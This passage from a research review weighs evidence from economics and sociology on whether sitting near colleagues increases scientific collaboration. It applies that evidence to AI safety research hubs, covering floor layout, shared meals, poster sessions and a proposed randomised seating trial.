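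This result can be consistent with the MIT studies, even though their data come from well after the internet arrived, because Kim and colleagues measured how much people published, while the MIT studies measured whom they published with. Someone who moves into a new building may write a paper with a neighbour instead of an old colleague across campus, and publish no more than before. Salazar Miranda and Claudel mention this possibility but could not test it. A long list of papers by members who met at a hub would therefore not prove that the hub had increased the amount of research.

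The economists also all had offices in some department. The advantage of having the most productive colleagues nearby faded, but a researcher who works alone at home might still gain from having any colleagues at all. Economics is a fair comparison in one respect, since AI safety researchers also do most of their work on computers and can share it online within minutes.

### A hub on several floors

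If 200 people spread themselves evenly over Constellation's five floors, only about a fifth of all pairs share one. The Michigan figures give a rough idea of the cost. Set the chance of a new collaboration between people in different buildings at 100. It is then 133 for people in the same building, and 157 for people on the same floor. Treating the 133 as the figure for colleagues on different floors, the average pair in the five-floor hub scores

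0.2 × 157 + 0.8 × 133 ≈ 138,

which is 12 per cent less than if everyone shared a floor.

The MIT data are too imprecise to confirm this. Salazar Miranda and Claudel estimated that the benefit of sharing a building fell by 0.04 papers per 100 pairs for each additional floor, with a margin of error three times as large. Four extra floors could have eliminated the benefit or made no difference. The distance curve does not resolve the question either, because Claudel and colleagues scaled their measure so that two people in the same building, however many floors apart, always counted as closer than two people in different buildings.

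A single large floor can also keep people far apart. At 10 square metres per person, 200 people need 2,000 square metres, and a square floor of that size is about 45 metres across. People on opposite sides would be close to the distance at which Allen's engineers rarely talked every week. A tall building may be little worse, especially if the people in it have reason to go to the same places.

The walking-path studies suggest how an operator could provide that reason. One dining room for all five floors makes everyone's routes overlap at lunch, while a kitchen on each floor saves people a trip in the lift but keeps them apart. If each anchor organisation has a floor to itself, the people most likely to bump into each other already have the same employer. Mixing small organisations and visitors on each floor would give them more chances to meet, but members of a team that needs to talk all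 day would have to walk further to reach each other.

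## What happened when researchers were moved together or apart

The effect of sitting close together is hard to separate from people's reasons for doing so. Asbestos removal on the Jussieu university campus in Paris made this easier. Over 17 years, labs had to move wherever the clean-up allowed, and many ended up with neighbours they had not chosen.

### The asbestos moves in Paris

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) treats the moves as a natural experiment. The French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its link to cancer, and a separate public body began clearing the campus the next year. It started with labs that were easy to move, such as mathematics and computer science labs, and left those with complicated equipment for later. Scientists told Catalini that they often had little notice and almost no say in where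 they went.

The study had four steps:

1. Catalini matched 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010 to the campus labs that had produced them, and worked out which building each lab occupied in each year.
2. He paired the labs with one another, which gave about 35,800 pairs, and recorded whether each pair published together in a given year.
3. He identified 383 pairs that the moves brought into the same building and 248 pairs that the moves separated.
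4. He compared each pair's record before and after its move, and subtracted the change over the same years among pairs that had not moved together or apart.

Economists call the last step difference in differences. Like the MIT comparison of each pair with itself, it removes the effects of anything permanent about a pair. It also removes the effects of campus-wide changes, such as changes in research funding.

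The moves were not random, and an influential lab might have lobbied to be placed beside a favourite partner. If many had done so, joint papers would probably have begun to increase before the labs moved. Catalini found that joint papers became more common only two years or more after a move.

### Who began working together

Only 0.4 per cent of pairs of labs published together in a given year. Sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points. Catalini says this made collaboration 3.5 times more likely, a figure that appears to come from dividing the increase alone by the average. Adding the increase to the average gives a rate of about 1.9 per cent, more than four times the average.

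In absolute terms the effect is small. If all 383 pairs had stayed together, the moves would have produced

383 × 0.0146 ≈ 5.6

more collaborating pairs a year. The effect was about twice as large for labs on the same floor, among those whose floor Catalini could identify.

Catalini suggests that proximity might help by lowering both search costs and what he calls execution costs, meaning the effort of meeting, coordinating and explaining complicated things once a project has begun. If search costs matter most, labs that know little of each other's work should gain most from becoming neighbours, and they should be able to keep collaborating after they separate. If execution costs matter most, collaboration should drop when labs move apart.

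To test this, he divided the pairs by how similar their papers' keywords were before the moves. The table shows the change in the yearly chance of a joint paper, in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error.

| Pairs of labs | After moving together | After moving apart |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.5 (± 1.1) | +1.0 (± 1.7) |
| Less similar keywords | +1.8 (± 1.8) | +2.4 (± 3.6) |
| More similar keywords | +0.6 (± 2.5) | −2.0 (± 2.2) |

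The pattern fits the search-cost explanation, and dividing the pairs by the literature they cited gives a similar result. But dissimilar labs gained only 1.2 points more than similar labs, with a margin of error of about 3 points on that difference, so the data do not establish that dissimilar labs gained more. At MIT, sharing a building helped people in the same field more than people in different fields.

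Catalini's conclusion that separation did not harm collaboration also needs some caution. Among pairs that published together at some point, he estimates that the number of joint papers fell by 36 per cent after separation, with a range from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of 18 per cent. Labs may well have kept their old partners, but the study could have missed a substantial loss. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, uses this study to argue that closeness is very important for starting a working relationship and much less important for keeping one.

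This delay means a hub could be judged too early. Ben Pace had seen few new joint projects at the Lightcone Offices, which closed after 19 months, but no effect was visible at Jussieu by that point either. AI researchers usually publish faster than chemists, so a hub for them may show results in less than two years.

### More hits, more weak papers and fewer distant partners

When labs did collaborate, moving together made them 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter. They produced fewer papers in the quarter below that, and possibly more in the bottom quarter. Separated labs produced fewer papers in the top quarter.

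Easier collaboration could explain both extremes. When a colleague is next door, a mediocre idea may seem worth trying, and it's easier to put more work into a good one. Catalini could count only published papers, so he would have missed the weakest projects. The most-cited papers came mainly from pairs that had worked on different topics before the moves.

New neighbours also partly replaced a lab's other partners, a possibility that Salazar Miranda and Claudel could not test at MIT. During the moves, labs in the same building gained 1.6 percentage points in their share of the campus addresses on a lab's papers, while labs elsewhere on campus lost 3.7, so other labs' combined share fell by 2.1 points. The share of international addresses seems to have fallen too.

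This comparison follows whole labs through a disruptive period, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of pairs. One scientist thought they had lost a year's work to the moves over a decade, while a theorist lost about a week. The labs did not publish less overall, but they may have kept more to themselves because they would not have picked their new neighbours. A hub's members choose to join, so they may lose less by spending more time with the people around them.

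### Neighbouring labs became more alike

Catalini also compared the references in two labs' papers to measure how much their reading overlapped. He left out papers the labs had written together, because those would have made any two collaborators look alike. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical references), the average pair scored 0.17. Labs' references were 20 per cent more similar five or more years after the labs became neighbours, which would raise an average pair's score to about 0.21.

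The change took at least two years to appear. Neighbouring labs also came to use more similar keywords, and began to publish in journals that were new to them but where their neighbours already published. The increase in shared references became statistically clear well before the increase in joint papers, so some of the influence probably passed between labs that had not yet written together, or never would.

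Labs that moved apart, by contrast, gradually came to cite different literature, even though they had been unusually similar in the two years before the move. Their collaborations may have survived, but they kept up less with each other's reading. A researcher who leaves a hub might likewise keep a co-author there but lose touch with what everyone else is discussing.

This is some of the best evidence that knowledge moves between neighbouring groups. It comes from citations in the labs' papers, so it does not depend on how well people remember informal conversations. The timing also makes it unlikely that the labs became neighbours because their interests were already converging.

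But the same process reduces variety. Two labs that have read the same papers have less to teach each other, and Catalini suggests that neighbours may use up their best opportunities to combine ideas. Labs that drift apart may later have more to offer each other. He did not test whether labs were adopting their neighbours' good ideas or their mistakes, and a count of references would not distinguish the two.

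Members of an AI safety hub have already read much of the same work when they arrive, so they probably benefit less from convergence than a physicist placed beside a chemist would. Convergence could also harm them more if the field's shared assumptions are wrong.

### Departments that lost colleagues in 1933

If working near good colleagues makes researchers more productive, losing those colleagues should make them less productive. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) tested this using the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars. Within two years, the dismissals had removed about 14 per cent of Germany's university physicists, 13 per cent of its chemists and 18 per cent of its mathematicians, including some of the world's best scientists, such as Albert Einstein and John von Neumann.

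Some departments lost over half their scholars while others at the same university lost none, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012), a Japanese review of the study. Waldinger followed the scientists who stayed, at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938, and compared departments that had lost colleagues with those that had not.

Waldinger found no evidence that losing local colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as the other theoretical physicists in a theoretical physicist's department. In the published version (Waldinger, 2012), he reports that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the output of those around them.

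Losing a co-author of average quality, by contrast, reduced a physicist's output by about 13 per cent and a chemist's by 16.5 per cent. The decline came entirely from losing co-authors with whom the scientist had published in the previous four years. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities.

Positions stood empty for years after the dismissals, and the same government was interfering in universities generally, so the number of colleagues nearby was not the only thing that changed. Waldinger found that the dismissals were unrelated to changes in incentives or to the number of committed Nazis in a department, and that changes in funding were unlikely to explain the results.

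A harder problem, which Borjas and Doran point out in their study of the emigration of Soviet mathematicians, is that those left behind lose a source of ideas but also face less competition. Studies measure the sum of these two effects. If losing a good neighbour cuts a scientist's output by 5 per cent, and getting that neighbour's equipment and students raises it by 5 per cent, the measured effect will be zero even though the neighbour was useful.

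Waldinger's result also complicates Kim, Morse and Zingales's suggestion that cheaper communication made local colleagues less important to economists. German scientists in the 1930s wrote to each other often but had no email, and local colleagues already seemed to make no difference to their output.

### When a star scientist died

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the collaborators of 112 leading academics who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' publication rate, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. According to MIT's announcement, *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), the decline appeared only several years after the death and did not affect collaborations already under way.

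Working on the same ideas as the star mattered more than working nearby. The people who did so, whom Azoulay and colleagues call an invisible college, lost the most. Collaborators down the corridor did not suffer much more than those in another city, which suggests that the loss of daily contact was not the main problem.

A death ends a person's letters, phone calls and introductions as well as their presence in the building, so the study is better evidence for the value of knowing someone than for the value of sitting near them. As Waldinger notes, the study also follows only the star's co-authors. It misses colleagues who talked to the star every week but never wrote a paper with them, and hubs are supposed to encourage those conversations.

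A later study found a benefit from such losses. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report that after an eminent life scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the affected fields, while other researchers published much more. The newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader. If so, a dominant figure can help close colleagues while discouraging outsiders from working in the field.

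### Why the Paris and German results differ

The Paris and German results can both be right because Catalini measured who worked with whom, while Waldinger measured how much each scientist produced. The MIT and economics studies can both be right for the same reason.

The events also differed in whether they brought researchers together or separated them. Neighbours can learn from each other and keep that knowledge after they part, so the harm from losing a neighbour may be smaller than the benefit of gaining one. The labs Catalini studied also showed no clear drop in collaboration after they were separated.

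Career stage may matter even more. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a department was very important for its doctoral students but made no difference to its professors. It suggests this is because young researchers have no professional network outside their own university. If this carries over to AI safety, an Astra or MATS fellow should gain much more from a hub than an established researcher does. Judging a hub by its senior residents' papers could therefore miss most of its effect.

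Averages across broad groups may also miss effects within narrower ones. Bosquet and colleagues used a national contest in France that determined where researchers worked. When they defined groups narrowly by field, gender and age, they found that colleagues affected one another's productivity, even if they never wrote together. Men gained a lot from other men, and the effect was half as large for every other gender combination. A hub may therefore help some members more than others, even if they all share the same space.

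### A cancelled conference

Even brief contact can affect whether researchers work together. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. Using data on 17,467 academics, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) found in *Lost in the Storm* that the cancellation reduced a would-be attendee's likelihood of writing an article with another would-be attendee by 16 per cent.

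*Lost in the storm*, a Times Higher Education article on a presentation of the research, reports a similar estimate. People due to attend went on to produce 548 joint papers, but the researchers calculated, using another political science conference for comparison, that they should have produced 624. The loss was greatest among people at distant institutions who worked on closely related subjects.

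The cancellation did not change people's offices, salaries or everyday colleagues, so it isolates the value of a meeting better than the Nazi dismissals isolate the value of a colleague. But it also deprived people of comments on their papers, which might have led to joint work in another way. Some would-be co-authors probably met at a later conference, and if so, the estimate understates the value of a first meeting.

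People with similar interests lost the most here, whereas in Paris the gains seemed to go to labs with different interests. This may be because people at a large conference choose sessions on their own subject, while a lab's neighbours on a crowded campus depend on where there is space. An AI safety hub is more like a conference in this respect, because it selects people by subject.

Campos and colleagues also found signs that conferences make co-authorship less clustered, whereas the labs in Paris turned inward during the moves. Short visits and events may therefore help a hub form some of its new partnerships without making its members so alike, though neither study tested that directly.

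### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) looked at more casual contact in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*. They used smartphone locations from 2016 and 2017 to follow about 51,500 people who worked at Silicon Valley firms that apply for patents. They counted a meeting when workers from two buildings spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square of about 150 by 150 metres. They checked whether firms whose workers met more often cited each other's patents more.

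They did, but people arrange to meet those they want to learn from. No outside event had changed who met whom, so Atkin and colleagues looked for meetings that firms were unlikely to have planned. For example, a caterer might have premises near Apple and a medical equipment company near Google. If workers from the caterer and the equipment company often end up in the same places, the layout of homes, roads and restaurants probably brings Apple's and Google's workers together too. The caterer and the equipment company have no reason to cite each other, so a shared interest in technology cannot explain why their workers meet.

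Atkin and colleagues estimated from this kind of variation alone that 25 per cent fewer meetings would mean about 8 per cent fewer citations. They left out the neighbours' meetings within five kilometres of either workplace and allowed for distance, travel time and differences in workers' income, education and race. People who use the same parts of the city might still work on related inventions for some other reason.

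Two phones being in the same city block is also weak evidence that their owners talked. This probably makes the measured link between meetings and citations smaller than the true one, though the method partly corrects for it. It is also unclear whether the meetings created new citations or moved them from one firm to another.

Estimates were similar whether they were based on the neighbours' meetings during working hours or at other times. Atkin and colleagues take this as evidence that unplanned encounters matter, since meetings during working hours should more often be in places suited to arranged meetings. They suspect that most of the useful encounters are between people who already know each other, such as former colleagues in a queue for coffee. If so, shared lunches at a hub may help members more once they have been introduced.

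### When companies removed the walls

Putting people in the same room does not guarantee that they will talk. Bernstein and Turban (2018), in *The impact of the ‘open’ workspace on human collaboration*, studied two large companies that replaced cubicles with open-plan offices to encourage conversation. Employees wore badges that detected whom they were facing and whether people nearby took turns speaking, but not what they said.

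| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who took part | 52 | 100 |
| Measurement before and after | Three weeks each | Eight weeks each |
| Time spent talking face to face | Down 72% | Down 67–71% |
| Email | Up 56% (sent) | Up 22–50% |

At the first company, face-to-face time fell from 5.8 hours a day per person to 1.7. The 5.8 figure is suspiciously high, and the badges may have counted some people who were only near a conversation. But removing walls should have made such false counts more common, so they are unlikely to explain the fall. Executives there also told Bernstein and Turban that productivity had declined by the company's own measures, but did not share those measures in detail.

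Neither company had a comparison group, because everyone in the study moved at about the same time, so a change in workload or management could have contributed to the results. Fewer than half of the affected employees took part, and they did ordinary corporate jobs such as sales, finance and product development. PBS's *Here's proof that open office layouts don't work* adds that the particular style of open office may be responsible. Studies of office layout have often contradicted each other, according to *Differential perceptions of teamwork, focused work and perceived productivity*.

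The result is consistent with the Allen curve, because desks at the second company stayed about two metres apart while employees lost privacy. Bernstein and Turban suggest that people in full view of one another avoid talking in front of an audience and send messages instead. Hub members may have even more reason to do so, since the person at the next desk could work for another organisation or help decide on their next grant.

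## Randomised trials of meetings and seating

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the effort of searching keeps researchers from finding partners. In early 2012, Harvard Medical School was offering its researchers up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of imaging, and applicants first had to attend an evening event. The experiment randomised which researchers met at these events.

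### Ninety minutes in the same room

The 402 participants came on one of three evenings. Each evening had four rooms of about 30 to 40 people, who were assigned to them at random. Half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around and talked to them, and after 45 minutes they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people who had shared a room had no advantage except their conversations.

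Applications were due about a month later. These are the results for pairs who came on the same evening:

| | Pairs | Applied together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | 6,702 | 19 | 0.28% |
| Different rooms | 19,962 | 33 | 0.17% |

Sharing a room raised the chance of a joint application by about 70 per cent. (Boudreau and colleagues say 75, apparently because they divided rounded figures.) But the chance remained tiny. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 17 would have applied together anyway, and a shared room added 12. With 33 other people in the room, a participant could expect

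33 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.04

extra partners, so about one person in 25 gained one.

If same-room pairs had applied together at the same rate as pairs from different rooms, 11 of them would have done so, so the event seems to have created about eight partnerships. The poster sessions took roughly 600 hours of people's time, or 75 hours per partnership, which is not much time if a partnership leads to a good paper. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room pairs and from other pairs. Boudreau and colleagues do not say whether such events are worth the time.

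There were also only eight partnerships, so luck could explain much of the result. Boudreau and colleagues give a range of 4 to 112 per cent for the increase, but the standard error in their main results implies a wider range, from a slight fall to a rise of about 160 per cent.

Nearly all the gain came from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers. Among these pairs, 1.3 per cent of those in the same room applied together, against 0.4 per cent of those in different rooms. For pairs in different areas, the rate was 0.14 per cent whether or not they shared a room. This is encouraging for AI safety hubs, whose members share a subject. In the Jussieu moves, however, labs with different interests seemed to gain more.

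The less structured contact had no detectable effect. People could mingle over refreshments between the two poster sessions, but attending on the same evening did not by itself make a pair more likely to apply together, and neither did having adjacent posters.

Harvard was a favourable setting because the participants worked for related institutions and had a grant to apply for. But few of them had worked together before, while many people at a hub already know each other. Pairs who had published together were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, nearly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room.

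### What remained after six years

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed 306 of the participants through their publications from 2013 to 2018. They had worn badges that recorded when two of them faced each other at close range for at least a minute. The figures imply that about 17 per cent of pairs in the same room talked, against 4 per cent of pairs in different rooms. A typical participant therefore spoke to five or six of the 33 others in the room.

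On average, sharing a room had no clear effect on how many papers a pair wrote together, how often they cited each other or how much they picked up from each other's work. Lane and colleagues found effects only when they divided the pairs by how much they had in common.

Lane and colleagues measured learning with the standard keywords that librarians and software attach to biomedical papers. They counted a keyword as transferred if one researcher in a pair had used it before the event and the other began using it afterwards. Among pairs with 3 to 11 keywords in common beforehand, talking raised the share of transferred keywords from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. That is about six more keywords per person, roughly as many as a single paper has. Pairs with fewer or more keywords in common showed no clear gain.

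The result for joint papers is less certain. Lane and colleagues report that talking led to 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, but the margin of error runs from 0.2 fewer to 2.6 more. A pair's areas could partly overlap only if at least one person's proposal covered two areas. About 4 per cent of proposals did, so the result depends on around 15 people.

Pairs in the same clinical area seemed to do worse if they talked, with about one fewer joint paper and three fewer citations of each other's work. Lane and colleagues suggest that people in the same area see each other as rivals. This may be partly right, but the sizes of the estimated effects are not believable, since the model predicts that pairs who talked would cite each other minus 2.2 times.

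The problem comes from how Lane and colleagues estimated the effect of talking. They took the difference between pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not, and divided it by the increase in conversations that a shared room produced, about 13 percentage points. This multiplies the difference, and any error in it, by about eight. Without that division, the differences are smaller. Over six years, same-area pairs who had shared a room cited each other 0.4 fewer times (± 0.3) and wrote 0.13 fewer papers together (± 0.15) than those who had not.

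Same-area pairs had applied together more often in the month after the event, so a hub that counted new joint projects after a few weeks could reach the opposite conclusion from one that waited for the papers.

### Start-ups with rooms from a waiting list

Office neighbours may see each other every day for a year, rather than for one evening, as at a poster session. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 start-ups that rented rooms in one of the largest technology co-working buildings in the United States between August 2014 and January 2017. When a start-up left, the managers gave its room to one from a waiting list, with priority for technology firms and local firms. They did not assign rooms by lottery, but newcomers had to take whatever room was free. Roche and colleagues found that similar start-ups did not end up closer together than others.

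Roche and colleagues measured whether start-ups copied their neighbours' software. They used a commercial database that tracks which tools a company's website uses, for example to count visitors or report errors. For each pair of start-ups on the same floor, they checked whether one had begun using a tool that the other already used. This happened in 53 per cent of pairs.

It was 2.2 percentage points more likely if the two were within 20 metres of each other on foot. The average start-up had 11 neighbours that close, so proximity led to

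11 × 0.022 ≈ 0.25

extra cases of copying per start-up, or one for every four. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors.

In percentage points, this effect is nearly 20 times that of sharing a room at Harvard, but it is only 4 per cent of the usual rate. Copying a tool is common and easy, while applying for a grant together is rare.

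The effect was somewhat larger, 3.3 points, when Roche and colleagues counted only tools that the neighbour had used before moving in. This makes it less likely that neighbours bought the same tools because a salesperson had visited their corridor. Proximity also made no difference for kinds of tool with few products to choose from, where a neighbour's advice would be least useful.

Kitchens, lift lobbies and sitting areas extended the effect over longer distances. Start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart influenced each other only if the shortest route between them passed through one of these common areas. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the gain for these pairs at over 4 percentage points. A common area made little difference for start-ups within 20 metres of each other.

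Dissimilar neighbours gained more from being close:

| Pair of start-ups | Gain from being within 20 metres |
|---|---|
| Different industry and type of customer | 3.7 points |
| Same industry or type of customer | 1.4 points |
| Few tools in common beforehand | 3.1 points |
| Many tools in common beforehand | 0.4 points |

At Harvard, similar pairs gained more in the short run. The two results are compatible because joint applicants need a subject that interests them both, while a neighbour's tip is useful only if it is new.

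The building also held a Friday lunch for about 250 people, and staff recorded the order in which people arrived. Close neighbours came to the same lunches more often and were more likely to be near each other in the queue. Dissimilar start-ups were less likely to come to the same lunches, but the link between shared lunches and copying was strongest for them. Since people chose whether to attend, those who came to the same lunches may already have been friends.

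Roche and colleagues also report that start-ups were most likely to raise money if they went to the lunches and had a moderately varied set of neighbours. Only 21 of the start-ups raised a first round of funding and only eight raised more than $1 million, so the evidence for this is weak.

### How closely the building resembles a hub

This is the closest tested equivalent of an AI safety hub. Constellation even has the same number of floors.

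| | Start-up building | AI safety hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Waiting list, with some priorities | Selection by subject and often by record |
| Choice of room | Whatever was free | Usually up to the operator and the teams |
| Similarity of members | 11% of pairs in the same industry | Nearly all work on AI safety or related subjects |
| Shared meals | One lunch a week | Lunch and dinner every weekday at Constellation and LISA |
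| Length of stay | About a third left each year | Years for anchor organisations, weeks or months for visitors |
| What neighbours can pass on | Web tools | Research methods, unpublished results, opinions |

Hub members may therefore have less to learn from their neighbours than the start-ups did, though a lawyer and an engineer in the same hub may have as little in common as two start-ups in different industries.

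Daily meals could make where people sit matter less, since people whose desks are 50 metres apart can still meet at lunch. But Roche and colleagues found that neighbours tended to arrive at lunch together. If they also eat together, meals may reinforce the effect of the seating plan.

The biggest difference between start-ups and AI safety researchers is in what they copy from their neighbours. A start-up that copies a poor tool can replace it, though Roche and colleagues did not test whether the copied tools were any good. A researcher who adopts a neighbour's mistaken view of which problems matter could lose years of work.

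### Conversation partners at a boot camp

In the Harvard trial, it mattered whether two people had a subject in common. *Conversations and Idea Generation* (Hasan and Koning, 2019) tested whether conversation partners' personalities matter too. Hasan and Koning randomly assigned conversation partners at a boot camp for aspiring founders, then compared the quality of the participants' product ideas. The boot camp lasted three weeks, and the task was to invent businesses for the Indian wedding industry, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why You Should Have an Extrovert on Your Startup Team*.

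Participants who were open to new experiences, a trait psychologists associate with creativity, produced significantly better ideas after talking to extroverts and worse ones after talking to introverts. Less open participants had mediocre ideas whoever they talked to.

The result limits the case for mixing people at random, because some pairings did not help and others did harm. Extroverts may have shared more of what they knew. If so, a format like Harvard's might help, since everyone has to explain an idea at a poster, though neither trial tested this.

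In a trial with 100 founders, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) likewise found that the value of peers' advice depended on which peer gave it.

In a second boot camp experiment, reported in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*, Hasan and Koning (2019) found that nearby teams had a large influence on teams whose members did not already know others at the boot camp. If the nearby teams performed one standard deviation better, such a team's prototype was two-thirds of a standard deviation better. This means that an average team of this kind, working beside teams that beat 84 per cent of the field, could expect to beat about 75 per cent.

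The same team could expect to beat only 25 per cent if it sat beside equally weak teams. Reshuffling seats may therefore mostly change who benefits rather than raise the average. But teams with many existing ties interacted less with their neighbours, so an operator might seat newcomers beside strong, well-connected teams. This should help the newcomers without making their neighbours do worse.

These were beginners working on short exercises. An experienced researcher who already has a good idea may have less to gain from a neighbour.

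### What this suggests for the building

The Michigan figures suggested that spreading a hub over five floors would reduce its new collaborations by about 12 per cent. In the start-up building, however, stairs made no difference once people were more than 20 metres apart. A hub with several floors should give more thought to who sits within 20 metres of whom than to who sits on which floor.

Common rooms are useful between groups that would otherwise be slightly too far apart. Extending the reach of a desk from 20 to 30 metres increases the area around it by

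(30 ÷ 20)² = 2.25 times,

or 1.5 times along a single corridor. A kitchen at the end of a corridor, where nobody passes it on the way to anyone else, would waste much of this.

For short meetings, the Harvard results favour giving people a task. A hub could ask every member to bring a poster and assign them to rooms by lot, ideally just before a grant deadline. Suppose that 200 people take part in five rooms of 40. Each room contains 780 pairs, so at the Harvard rate the session would produce

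5 × 780 × 0.0012 ≈ 4.7

extra partnerships. The real number could be higher because the members share a subject, or lower because many of them have already met. Organisers who want people to learn from each other should probably avoid putting close colleagues in the same room. Lane and colleagues' results favour people who have some interests in common but do not work on the same thing.

### A trial with a hub's own seating plan

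A hub could test these ideas by assigning desks at random. This would not show whether joining a hub helps, since everyone in the trial would already be a member, but it would show what neighbours do to each other. Visiting fellows would be the easiest people to start with, because they need a new desk anyway and have fewer ties in the building. A larger version might work like this:

1. The operator lists the teams that must sit together, the rooms needed for confidential work and any personal needs, such as quiet. People who do not want to take part keep their desks.
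2. A computer program generates 1,000 seating plans that meet these conditions and picks one at random.
3. Before the move and every month after it, participants report whom they talked to about research, which methods they took up and which projects they started or dropped. They also privately answer 20 or so questions on which they might disagree, such as how soon AI will be able to do their own jobs.
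4. After six months the program draws a new plan, while the analyst continues to track the joint papers of former neighbours.
5. The analyst checks whether people who sat close together influenced each other more than those who would have done so under the 999 unused plans.

The private questions would test the criticism that hubs make their members think alike. If neighbours' answers converge more than other people's, proximity is changing opinions. Questions whose answers become known within a year would also show whether the neighbours were converging on the truth.

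New collaborations would be hard to study in a single round. Five floors of 40 people contain 3,900 same-floor pairs. If 28 per cent of them were within 20 metres, as in the start-up building, there would be about 1,090 close pairs. At the Harvard rates, two of these would start a joint project if proximity had no effect, and three would if it helped as much as sharing a room did. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. After four rounds the numbers would be about 7 and 12, a difference that would still be only borderline detectable.

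Conversations, borrowed methods and changes of opinion are much more common, so six months might be enough to study them. Several hubs could also run the same trial and combine their results. Innovation Growth Lab, in its advice on experiments with businesses, notes that many studies have only 100 to 300 participants and argues that they are still worth doing.

Running a trial across several shared offices is feasible. For *Learning to Quit?* (2024), Bailey, Fehder and colleagues randomly offered short, intensive training to some of 553 science and technology start-ups in 12 American co-working spaces. The trained start-ups were more likely to close and did so sooner, but those that survived were more likely to raise outside money. The training would have looked harmful if judged by survival alone, but it may have helped founders give up on bad ideas. Similarly, a researcher whose neighbour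 points out a fatal flaw in the first week may gain more than one who finds a co-author, so the monthly survey should ask about dropped projects.

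## Remote and in-person work compared

What a shared room adds depends on the arrangement it replaces, and people often use "remote work" for all of these:

- Remote workers do their jobs from home and seldom see colleagues in person.
- Hybrid workers split the week between home and an office.
- A distributed team has members based in different places, each of whom may go to a busy office every day.

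Joining a hub can change whether someone works remotely without changing whether their team is distributed. For example, someone who works at home for a non-profit with staff in four countries is a remote worker on a distributed team. If she takes a desk at LISA, she is no longer remote, but her team is still distributed. Most studies compare working in an office with one's own colleagues to having no office. At a hub, most of the people around a researcher work for other organizations, so these results apply imperfectly.

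### New ideas over video

In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022), Brucks and Levav studied pairs of people trying to think of new ideas, first in a laboratory and then in a field experiment at a telecommunications company. According to Nature Asia, 1,490 people at sites in five countries worked in random pairs, either face to face or by video call. Each pair thought up product ideas and chose one to submit to the company. The face-to-face pairs produced more ideas, and more creative ones.

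Working over video did not make people worse at choosing among their ideas. Scientific American reports that the final ideas of the video and in-person groups did not differ in quality, so the extra ideas made no visible difference to what the company received. Extra ideas could still matter in research, where a group that abandons its first idea after a month needs a second one.

Brucks and Levav attribute the result to attention. People in the same room let their eyes wander, while people on a call look at the screen, and the laboratory study used eye-tracking to check this. Brucks and Levav think that a narrower view also narrows the search for ideas. Picking the best idea requires concentration, so looking at a screen doesn't hinder it. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that Brucks advises turning the camera off while looking for ideas, so that people can walk and look around. If that works,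 a remote team could recover some of the loss at no cost.

Brucks and Levav excluded from their experiment a group of engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and were more interested in the refreshments than in the task. Random assignment still protects the comparison at the other sites. The larger limitation is that the pairs met for only one session, on a task someone else had set. Horvát and Uzzi (2022), in *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, call the work a first step towards knowing which ways of communicating are best for creativity.

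### Distributed teams and breakthroughs

A research project takes many meetings, and its results can take years to judge. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compares the local and distributed teams behind 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020.

They identified breakthroughs with the disruption score, which depends on what later papers cite. If later papers cite a work but ignore everything in its reference list, the work has apparently replaced what came before. If they cite it together with its references, it has apparently built on them. The score is

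D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the work and at least one reference, and c is the number that cite at least one reference but not the work. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that 10 later papers cite only the work, 5 cite it along with its references, and 35 cite only the references. The score is then

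(10 − 5) ÷ (10 + 5 + 35) = 0.10,

which is mildly disruptive. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. A 2001 paper on the human genome, which Watson also helped to write, scores −0.017.

Lin and colleagues mostly counted a work as disruptive if its score was above zero. By that measure, 28 per cent of papers whose authors all worked in one city were disruptive, compared with 22 per cent of papers whose authors were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67 and 55 per cent.

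Distributed teams also differ from local ones in size, field and experience. Lin and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared each author's local and distributed work. The gap in the share of disruptive work shrank to 20.4 per cent for local papers against 19.5 per cent for distributed ones, and 58.2 against 56.5 per cent for patents. Even if distance caused all of the remaining gap, a distributed group that wrote ten papers a year would lose one disruptive paper about every 11 years.

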